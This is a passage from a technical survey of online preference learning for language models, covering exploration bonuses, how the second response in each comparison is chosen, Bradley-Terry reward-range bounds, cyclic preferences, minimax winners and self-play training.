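It is less clear that wider exploration caused these gains. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that the ten most common directions account for 59% of the variation among DEPO's pairs and 69% among DPO's. They also report an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum for DEPO. The two DEPO figures can't both be right, because if ten directions account for 59% of the variation, their formula limits the effective dimension to about 29 out of a maximum of 512, or 6%.

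### Checking a training run

To test a bonus, a developer can train with and without it, sample from both policies on the same prompts at the same temperature, and record log π_ref(y|x) for each response. If the bonus leads the policy to rarer responses, the distribution of these values should shift downwards. Li and colleagues found this shift in the last iteration when they compared their corrected bonuses with iterative DPO.

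Longer responses have lower log-probabilities whatever they contain, so the comparison should use responses of similar length or average the log-probability per token. Nonsense also has a low probability under the reference model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the incoherence of responses from 0 to 3. Under the KL penalty, the corrected bonuses produced scores between 1.08 and 1.32, compared with 1.24 for DPO.

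The mean of log π_ref over a policy's own responses equals minus the policy's entropy minus its KL divergence from the reference policy, so a lower mean does not necessarily indicate more varied responses. In the three-response example, the mean is −0.36 for the reference policy and −4.6 for a policy that always gives C and has therefore stopped exploring. Logging entropy, or the number of substantively different responses per prompt, alongside the mean distinguishes greater variety from a shift away from the reference policy. In Li and colleagues' runs, the reference probabilities fell but variety hardly changed, with the share of distinct four-word sequences at 84.2% with DPO and at most 84.5% with a corrected bonus.

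## Choosing the second response in each comparison

The exploration terms in the last two sections change which responses the policy tends to give, but how informative a label is also depends on the other response in the comparison. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes the standard loop as drawing both responses from the current policy. The analysed versions of XPO and SELM draw one from the reference policy instead. Either choice can make nearly every label uninformative, for different reasons.

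### Why a weak opponent wastes labels

Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and we compare each with a third whose reward is 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 8,100. Each needs about 110,000 comparisons before the difference between their win rates reaches two standard errors. If we compare the two with each other instead, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons give the same confidence.

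The information a label provides about the reward gap is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, p(1−p), where p is the chance of winning. The last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Chance of winning | Slope | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 38 |
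| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

(As with the ensemble methods, a close contest teaches little if the learner already knows that it is close.)

Imperfect judges make a weak opponent even less useful. If they choose at random 2% of the time, the number of labels needed rises from 110,000 to about 14 million. A deterministic judge that always picks the higher-scoring response also makes a weak opponent useless, because both responses beat that opponent every time and no number of labels is enough to distinguish them.

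Large gaps are plausible when one answer is simply right. If judges prefer the correct solution 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9.

### How the reward range enters the guarantees

Comparisons limit the error in predicted win probabilities, but regret counts rewards, so the proofs have to convert one into the other:

error in reward ≈ error in win probability / σ′(gap).

At a reward gap of R, 1/σ′(R) = exp(R) + 2 + exp(−R). For R = 10 this is about 22,000, so an error of 0.00001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in the reward. XPO's bound on the shortfall contains exp(2R) and shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given shortfall therefore grows like exp(4R), which is about 55 at R = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at R = 10.

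Xie and colleagues call this exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees have it. Chen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that it comes from how the second response is chosen, because the conversion adds a large factor only when the two responses are far apart in reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that later work optimizes preference regret instead of reward regret to avoid this dependence.

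### Where the second response can come from

| Source | What the labels measure | How it can fail | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | improvement over the starting model | the policy wins almost every time once it has improved | XPO and SELM, as analysed |
| Current policy | differences among the responses it gives now | responses it has stopped giving never get compared | online DPO, VPO |
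| Equal mix of all policies so far | improvement over the training history | weak early policies stay in the mix | a variant of XPO |
| Policy refreshed at intervals | improvement since the last refresh | the opponent becomes weak if the interval is too long | SE-POPO, as analysed |
| Previous policy | the effect of the latest update | almost the same as the current policy if updates are small | the algorithm of Li and Yan |

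Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small. This can happen even when the reference policy covers the good responses well. They don't give an example, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Li and Yan, includes one for VPO.

Response A has reward 1, and B and C have reward 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, so finding A should be easy. VPO measures rewards relative to a calibration policy, which gives A more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include A, and the data don't show how B and C compare with it. The optimistic reward function then gives A the lowest possible reward, because this makes B and C look as good as possible relative to the calibration policy. The next policy produces almost only B and C, and comparing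 those two leaves their advantage over A as uncertain as before.

If the learner allows rewards between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the policy gives A less than 0.005% of the time. The learner has at least a 16% chance of losing at least half a point in every round after the first, for about 11,000 rounds. A learner that kept drawing responses from the reference policy would probably sample A within a few rounds. The example depends on a calibration policy that favours the best response, so it doesn't show that online DPO without a bonus would get stuck here.

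Taking the second response from the calibration policy would fix this, and XPO and SELM do so, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. But this choice can also fail. In Li and Yan's other example, A has reward 0, B has reward R and C has reward R − 2, and the reference policy gives B and C with probability 1/κ each. For a long time, every comparison is labeled as a win for B or C over A. Those labels are consistent with B and C both having the maximum reward, so the policy splits evenly between them.

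With R = 10 and κ = 10,000, this stall can last 10,000 rounds. When κ is large enough, it lasts ½·exp(R) rounds. At β = 0.1, the policy loses about 0.93 per round because half its responses are C. A few labels comparing B with C directly would show that B is better, since B wins 88% of the time. The proposition guarantees the stall only with a probability of at least 1/64, but it shows that the exponential dependence on reward range isn't just a weakness of the proofs.

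### SE-POPO: raising the opponent in stages

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, keeps an opponent fixed for a while and then replaces it with the policy that learned to beat it. The inner loop, called POPO, works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from a fixed sampler π_sam, and ask the judge which is better.
2. Choose the next policy by minimizing L_DPO(π) − α·G(π).
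3. After T rounds, return an equal mix of the policies from all rounds.

The bonus is

G(π) = E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′))], with y from π and y′ from π_sam,

where r̂ is the implicit reward. G is the chance of beating the sampler according to the policy's own implicit rewards. A reward-based bonus roughly doubles if a policy claims a reward of 20 instead of 10, but G is already almost 1 at 10 and has nowhere to go.

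The outer loop starts with the reference policy as the sampler. It runs POPO R times, rounded up to a whole number, and uses the result of each run as the sampler for the next.

For a fixed sampler, regret is the shortfall in the chance of beating it. Chen and colleagues assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that win probabilities are linear in d known features, though an appendix relaxes the linearity. With N candidate reward functions, POPO's regret is then at most of order

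√(d·T·log(T/d)·log(N/δ)) + β·T·C_KL,

where C_KL is the KL divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the reference policy. The reward range R doesn't appear.

To return to rewards, they prove a lemma. Let y⋆ be the best response and y′ the opponent. If r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

A response that is at most 1 point better than the opponent wins at most 73% of the time. The proof then considers two cases. In the first, y⋆ wins more than 80% of the time or y wins less than 45% of the time. The two win probabilities then differ by at least 0.05, so 20R times the difference is at least R, the largest possible shortfall. In the second, both responses lie on a part of the curve where the slope is at least 0.14, so a small difference in win probability means a small difference in reward.

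The inequality can fail without the condition on y′. With rewards of 10 and 9 and an opponent with reward 0, the right-hand side would be 200 × 0.000078 = 0.016, but the true shortfall is 1.

SE-POPO therefore needs a sampler that is nearly as good as the policies it is compared with, and it builds one in stages. Suppose the best reward is 10, each policy's responses all have the same reward, and each run of POPO produces a policy whose probability of beating its opponent is within 0.1 of the best possible. Against an opponent with reward 0, the first policy wins at least 90% of the time, so its reward is at least 2.2. If that policy is the next opponent, the second run guarantees a reward of 4.4, and repeating this three more times guarantees 6.5, 8.4 and 9.4. A single run against the original opponent would have to get within 0.00004 of the best win probability to guarantee 9.4.

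Combining the stages, SE-POPO comes within ε of the best reward using about

d·R⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of R comes from the number of stages and the other six from the accuracy each stage needs. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, compared with the 2 × 10¹⁷ in XPO's bound. It is still far too large to help in planning a labelling budget, since an accuracy of 0.1 would take a billion comparisons per feature before constants and logarithms.

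The guarantee is also for reward without the KL penalty, unlike XPO's. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which suggests a value well below 0.001 for a million rounds.

### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

Computing G's gradient requires new samples from the policy during training, which was too slow for Chen and colleagues. They dropped the policy's own response from the bonus, leaving

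α · E[σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)))], with y′ from π_sam.

The simplification provably changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the regret bound keeps the same form. Like XPO's bonus, the simplified bonus lowers the log-probability of the sampler's responses, but its sigmoid weakens this effect once a response's implicit reward is far from zero.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three iterations, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives the final results.

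| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out training prompts, same judge | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

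SE-POPO comes first on every quality measure, but its lead over XPO on held-out prompts is only 0.3 points. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, but Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose α for both exploration methods. SE-POPO is best on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two.

These runs don't test the staged sampler, because both responses came from the latest policy. That policy also served as the reference policy for the next iteration. All three policies were identical at the start of an iteration, so the expected gradient of the bonus was zero at that point, as it is for XPO. In the third iteration, α was zero for both methods.

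The methods also differed in the strength of the bonus. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, SE-POPO's initial push on each sampled response in the first iteration is αβ/4 = 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for XPO. The difference in their results may therefore be partly due to the greater strength of SE-POPO's bonus rather than a better design.

### Comparing each policy with the one before

Li and Yan trace both of their examples to the same problem, which is that the comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy. VPO looks for responses that might beat a fixed baseline, and then compares them with each other. XPO and SELM compare them with the baseline, but the baseline may be too weak to teach anything. Li and Yan's algorithm moves the baseline along with the policy. In round t:

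1. Compare one response from π_{t−1} with one from π_t.
2. Fit a reward function r_{t+1} by minimizing ℓ(r) − α_t·J⋆(r), as in VPO, but measure rewards relative to the mean reward of responses from π_t.
3. Set π_{t+1} to the best KL-penalized policy for r_{t+1}.

The fitted reward is optimistic about how much π_{t+1} can improve on π_t, and the next comparison is between those two policies. In the VPO example, once the policy gives only B and C, they become the baseline, and A might beat them by the most. The next policy therefore shifts to A, which is then compared with B or C.

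They analyse a single prompt with K possible responses. Their bound on regret is

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in K, R and log T).

Here κ again measures how rarely the reference policy produces good responses. If one response has more than τ times the odds of beating another, the reference policy can be at most κ times less likely to produce it than the other. With κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the factor κ^β is only about 2.5, whereas the stall in the fixed-reference example grows in proportion to κ.

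The exponent of T is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, so regret grows faster under a stronger penalty. In the earlier results, by contrast, a penalty made regret logarithmic. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors always makes regret grow faster with T. KL-UCB avoids both the exponential factors and the faster growth, but it requires numerical scores instead of comparisons.

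The algorithm has not been tested in experiments. Its bound includes K², so it is meaningless for whole texts, and the algorithm needs the same hard optimization over reward functions as VPO does before its simplification to a DPO loss. The query rule is easier to adopt, because a developer only has to keep the previous checkpoint and sample one response from it. Each update in ordinary training is small, so the checkpoint would have to be several updates old for this to differ much from sampling both responses from the current policy.

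### Tests of the opponent on language models

Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the starting model. The win rates against the starting model were 86.95% and 86.83%, respectively, after the second iteration, and 91.2% and 89.4% after the third. Average rewards differed much more, at −3.35 and −4.09 after the second iteration and −0.02 and −2.63 after the third. (The paper's ablation swaps the last two figures, but its main results give −0.02 for the run that uses only the current policy.) A large difference in reward is expected to have little effect on the win rate against a weak opponent, because the logistic curve relating reward to win rate is nearly flat there.

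Shi, Zhou and Du made the same comparison in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), using two datasets and three random seeds. They also tested their own mixed sampler. The table gives average win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Source of the pair | Safe-RLHF, iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
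| Both from the current policy | 71.0 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Current and reference policies | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

On Iterative-Prompt, the reference opponent helped early but did worse later, as expected if it had become too weak. On Safe-RLHF, it did no worse by the end. Three iterations may be too few for the problem to appear, because a label at a win rate of 80% still carries about two thirds as much information as a label at 50%.

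The mixed sampler comes from a theory that bounds error by the number of gradient steps and sets no limit on labels. Shi and colleagues assume exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. When DPO trains on uniformly drawn pairs, the error in the implied reward differences after T steps is at most 0.588^T. With the mixed sampler, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

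The mixed sampler is faster because it draws lopsided pairs more often. DPO's gradient is weak for these pairs, where the logistic curve is flat, and the sampler compensates by drawing each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(gap). This seems to contradict the case for a strong opponent, but the correction is mild when rewards differ by at most 1, since the factor only varies between 4 and 5.1. For a gap of 10, the sampler would have to draw the pair 5,500 times as often as an even one, which with noisy labels would waste comparisons just as a weak opponent does.

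For language models, some of the pairs come entirely from the current policy. In the others, the responses come from distributions proportional to

π^(3/2)·π_ref^(−1/2) and π^(1/2)·π_ref^(1/2),

which Shi and colleagues approximate by combining the two models' next-token scores. The second distribution lies halfway between the reference policy and the current one. In the three-response example from the first section, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives C 66% of the time. The two distributions give it 86% and 34% of the time, so the opponent is weaker than the policy but much stronger than the reference policy, which gives C 10% of the time.

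The mixed sampler beat drawing both responses from the current policy by 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF. On Iterative-Prompt the gain was 0.9 points, which is within the variation between seeds. The judge in these runs supplied exact preference probabilities rather than single choices, so the results are better evidence about optimization than about reducing the number of labels needed.

A developer can check for a weak opponent by logging how often the current policy's response wins. A label carries about 36% as much information at a win rate of 90% as at 50%, and this falls to 19% at 95% and 4% at 99%. If the rate exceeds 95%, the developer can replace the opponent with a recent checkpoint with almost no effort. A rate near 50% is a good sign only if the two responses differ in substance.

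## Defining the best policy when preferences form cycles

Most methods so far assume that every response has a true reward, so a best response exists even if it is hard to find. Suppose that, for one prompt, judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. No set of scores can match all three majorities. A reward model trained on these judgments still produces scores, but the response it ranks highest depends on which comparisons are in its training data.

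### What a reward model learns from a cycle

The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit for four ways of collecting unlimited data, with the lowest score set to zero. The last two columns compare the top-ranked response with the response that beats it.

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranked first | Predicted win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | C | 60% against B | 40% |
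| A–B and B–C | 1.25 | 0.41 | 0 | A | 78% against C | 20% |
| A–B and A–C | 0.85 | 0 | 2.23 | C | 90% against B | 40% |
| B–C and A–C | 0 | 1.79 | 1.39 | B | 86% against A | 30% |

In the first row, A and B each win 45% of their comparisons and C wins 60%. The best fit gives A and B the same score and C a slightly higher one, which reproduces these averages even though C loses to B. Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is left out.

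Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the fitted model gives every response its correct win rate against that policy, so it ranks responses by how often they beat the policy that generated the data.

This matters for online training, where the policy that generates the data keeps changing. If the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C has the highest win rate against it, at 73%. The highest win rate passes to B if the policy mostly gives C, and to A if it mostly gives B, with the same 80/10/10 split. A learner that refits its reward on fresh data and moves towards the top response can therefore cycle through the three responses indefinitely.

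A model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins avoids the problem in principle, because with unlimited data it learns the true win rate of each pair, however often that pair came up. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep such a model across rounds and add to its training data, though with limited data it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

### How consistent judges can produce a cycle

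A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

In the running example, the three win rates add up to 2.1. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the win rates could add up to at most 2 if every judge were consistent. At least a tenth of the judges must therefore have cyclic preferences themselves. A judge might, for example, look for accuracy when comparing A with B, clarity when comparing B with C, and brevity when comparing C with A.

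### Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winners

Voting theory offers several definitions of a best option:

- A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option more than half the time. The example has none.
- A *Borda winner* has the highest average win rate against a randomly chosen option. Here it is C.
- A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other options. Here all three tie with one win each.

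Adding copies of an option can change which option is the Borda or Copeland winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) consider this a serious weakness. One extra copy of B makes A the Copeland winner, because A now beats two options. Two extra copies make A the Borda winner as well, with an average of 57.5% against 50% for C. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so under these definitions the best answer could depend on how many paraphrases of each answer are in the pool.

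### The minimax winner

Dudík and colleagues propose a randomized policy as the goal instead. A policy π is a *minimax winner*, or von Neumann winner in their terminology, if for every response b

Σ π(a) · P(a beats b) ≥ ½, summed over responses a.

To find the best policy in the example, we subtract ½ from each win rate. A leads B by 0.2, B leads C by 0.1, and C leads A by 0.3. An opponent that always gives A must gain nothing on average, so 0.2·π(B) = 0.3·π(C). The same must hold for an opponent that always gives B, so 0.2·π(A) = 0.1·π(C). Since the probabilities sum to 1, A gets 1/6, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/3.

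| Opponent's response | Opponent's win rate against the minimax winner |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

A mixture of these responses can't do better than 50% either. B gets half the probability despite its low average win rate, because it is the only response that beats C, and C has the largest lead in the cycle. Adding copies of a response does no harm, since copies of B, for example, would share B's half of the probability.

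A minimax winner always exists. This can be shown with a game in which two players each choose a policy and the first player's payoff is the chance that its response wins. If both must choose a single response, moving second is an advantage. The first player can guarantee itself only 40%, by choosing C, while the lowest limit the second can put on the first's payoff is 60%. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two values equal the same number, v, when players may randomize. The players have the same options, so the most the second can guarantee itself is also v, and the lowest limit it can put on the first's payoff is therefore 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is ½.

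The idea comes from voting theory. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces it to *maximal lotteries*, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

### Dueling bandits and their regret

Machine learning researchers came to the minimax winner through the *dueling bandits* problem, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. In each round, a learner picks two of K options and observes only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines the usual regret as the average, over the two chosen options, of how far the best option's probability of beating each one exceeds ½. A stricter version counts only the worse of the two choices, and a more lenient version counts only the better.

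All these versions need a best option. If we took the Borda winner, C, as the best, a learner that always compared B with itself would have a regret of −0.1 per round, because C loses to B.

Dudík and colleagues instead measure the learner against whichever policy would have done best against its choices. Let m(a,b) be the chance that a beats b minus the chance that b beats a. If the learner compares a_t with b_t on prompt x_t, its regret is

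max over π of ½ · Σ [ m(π(x_t), a_t) + m(π(x_t), b_t) ], summed over t = 1 to T.

A learner that compares C with itself for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 200, because B would have beaten C 60% of the time. If the learner draws both choices from the minimax winner, no fixed response has a positive expected total. When a Condorcet winner exists and the preferences stay fixed, this definition of regret agrees with that of Yue and colleagues up to a constant factor.

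Dudík and colleagues treat whole policies as the options, so their winner is a random choice among policies. This raises a storage problem if each policy is a separate language model. But a language model already samples its responses, so a single one can represent a mixture like the one in the example. (How to train one towards it is a matter for the next section.)

### Adding the KL penalty

The preference game ignores the reference policy. Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for both players, so the first player's payoff becomes

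P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. This is because, against a fixed opponent π′, the win rate is linear in π and the penalty is strictly convex, so only one policy is a best reply. Its formula is the equilibrium formula from the first section, with π′ as the opponent.

Suppose that π₁ and π₂ form an equilibrium, with the first player using π₁ and the second using π₂. The players are interchangeable, so they can swap policies and still be in equilibrium. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, pairing the first player's policy from one equilibrium with the second player's policy from another also gives an equilibrium, so there is one in which both players use π₁. Then π₁ and π₂ are both best replies to π₁, and since there is only one best reply, they must be the same.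 The same reasoning rules out a second equilibrium.

Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For example, if judges are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is a minimax winner. The penalty selects the mixture with the reference policy's proportions.

The next table gives the equilibrium in the example when the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

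| β | A | B | C | Highest win rate of any response against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.356 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.438 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 50.3% |
| No penalty | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 50.0% |

With a strong penalty, the most common response is C, which does best against the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the policy has to do well against stronger opponents, and B becomes the most common response.

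The same β is a stronger penalty here than in reward-based training. For two nearly even responses, the difference in Bradley-Terry rewards is about four times the win rate's excess over ½. If 51% of judges prefer A to B, the reference policy gives each response half the time and β is 0.01, reward-based training leads to a policy that gives A 98% of the time, while the game's policy gives A 73% of the time. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues chose β = 0.05 for the reward-based baseline and 0.008 for the game.

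The goals can differ even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In another example by Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and every policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. A mixture of only those two has an average reward of 0.73, more than the third response's 0.69, yet the third response wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. This can happen because a very high reward can raise the average a lot, but it can't raise a response's chance of winning a comparison above 100%.

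### How often judges produce cycles

The case for the game is weaker if cycles are rare or result from errors. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, a reward can agree with every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. They estimate that, for three responses, about 6% of all ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1.

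That second result is about random rankings, not data from raters. It assumes that each judge builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Under this model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Unless the weights are equal, the cycles come from polling a small panel and would disappear if the panel were large enough. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust majorities among three raters, but little reason to think that people's preferences are cyclic.

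Preferences can contain a cycle and still have a single best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so the minimax winner is the fourth response alone.

Human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models, depart from the Bradley-Terry model but show little sign of cycles among the top-ranked models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million votes and finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard's order. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), the votes violate several stricter consistency conditions, but GPT-4 still beats every other model in the selection. Both results average over many prompts, so they could hide cycles among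 the responses to a single prompt.

Evidence about cycles on single prompts comes from AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models.

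Both judges are old, and current ones may well be more consistent. The figures also suggest that many cycles come from a judge that can't tell the answers apart, and Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the order of the answers. Aiming for an equilibrium then spreads probability over answers according to the judge's mistakes, when a better judge might have found a clear winner.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cyclic choices can come from switching between several orderings, each of them consistent. If a judge's cycles arise this way, finding out what makes it switch may help more than averaging over the orderings.

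Tests of models that can represent cyclic preferences often use artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes building them from existing ratings by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for instance from honesty to helpfulness, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does much the same. These tests show that a model can learn a cycle, but not that human raters produce any. On real summarization data, the pairwise model that Munos and colleagues trained agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size, which gives each summary a single score. The pairwise model's advantage was therefore small, and some of it may have nothing to do with cycles.

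### What the equilibrium does not guarantee

If cycles are common and real, the minimax winner has two properties that voting theorists value. It always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, barring ties, it gives only responses from the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If a response D lost to A, B and C, the minimax winner would never give it.

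Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs keep these properties. They replace the win rate t with a function Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at ½, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

Many functions qualify, and they lead to different policies. In the example, using the win rate itself gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, while using its log-odds, log(t/(1−t)), gives 0.15, 0.53 and 0.32. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers also keeps the equilibrium in the Smith set. In the example, that payoff gives each response a probability of one third. The voting criteria therefore limit which responses may appear but do not determine their probabilities.

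A learned judge can violate this condition when its preferences depend on the order of the options. For example, it might prefer A to B with probability 0.7 when A comes first, and B to A with probability 0.4 when B comes first, although the two should add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee that they do. Averaging over both orders, as Guo and colleagues did with their language-model judge, restores the condition.

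The minimax winner can also ignore a large minority. If 51% of judges prefer A to B, it always gives A, and if that share falls to 49%, it always gives B. One might prefer a policy that matches the split and gives A 51% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this *preference matching* means giving each response a probability proportional to exp(r). Shi and colleagues prove that games of this kind cannot achieve preference matching in general, because no payoff that meets their assumptions makes every possible target policy the unique equilibrium. They assume that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and that neither this function nor the payoff for identical responses depends on the target policy or the number of responses.

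The theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty at β = 1, a uniform reference policy and log-odds as the payoff, Bradley-Terry preferences lead to the matching policy, because each player then maximizes the KL-penalized reward. This exception is only theoretical, because a uniform distribution over all possible texts is not a useful reference policy.

Cai and Zheng show that the loss of variety is a disadvantage when users see several samples and pick their favourite. In the 51% example, ten samples from the minimax winner are all A, so 49% of users would still prefer B. With two samples from an even mixture of A and B, at least 87% of users would get something they like at least as much as any single alternative. In general, k samples from the minimax winner may guarantee this for barely more than half of users. Cai and Zheng prove that k samples from a suitable policy can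 always guarantee it for a share of k/(k+1), and that no method can guarantee more. This policy is the equilibrium of a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat the best of the others' responses.

A developer's choice depends on what users will see. If they see a single answer, the minimax winner ensures that no alternative wins a majority against it on average, but it can completely ignore a large minority. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group can also protect minorities, but it requires a reward for each group.

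## Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Finding the minimax winner of three responses takes a few lines of algebra. For a language model, nobody can write down the table of win rates, so the usual approach is to play the preference game repeatedly and improve the policy a little each round.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

As before, a's margin over b, written m(a,b), is the chance that a beats b minus the chance that b beats a. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have won in total by using the best fixed policy against the same opponents. A learning rule is no-regret if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do.

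When two no-regret learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium. If their regrets after T rounds are R₁ and R₂, the average policies have a duality gap of at most (R₁ + R₂)/T. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, traces the link between no-regret learning and equilibrium to Blackwell and Hannan in the 1950s, and the averaging result for zero-sum games to Freund and Schapire in 1999.

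The standard no-regret rule is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge. Against an opponent q_t, it updates

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · exp(η · m(y, q_t)),

where η is the step size. Responses that beat the opponent gain probability, but only gradually. A learner that jumps to the best reply each round does much worse. In the previous section's example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it would play C, then B, then A, then C again. Its average stays near one third each, and C beats that mixture 56.7% of the time however long the learner continues.

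### One learner playing itself

Training two learners against each other requires keeping two language models in memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough. Their algorithm, SPO, runs a no-regret learner against its own current policy. If the learner's regret over T rounds is Reg(T), the average of its T policies is within 2·Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner.

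The proof starts with two players who use the same update rule and the same starting policy. Because m(b,a) = −m(a,b), both players are trying to raise their margin over a common opponent. They therefore make the same update and have the same policy in every round, so the second player can be dropped.

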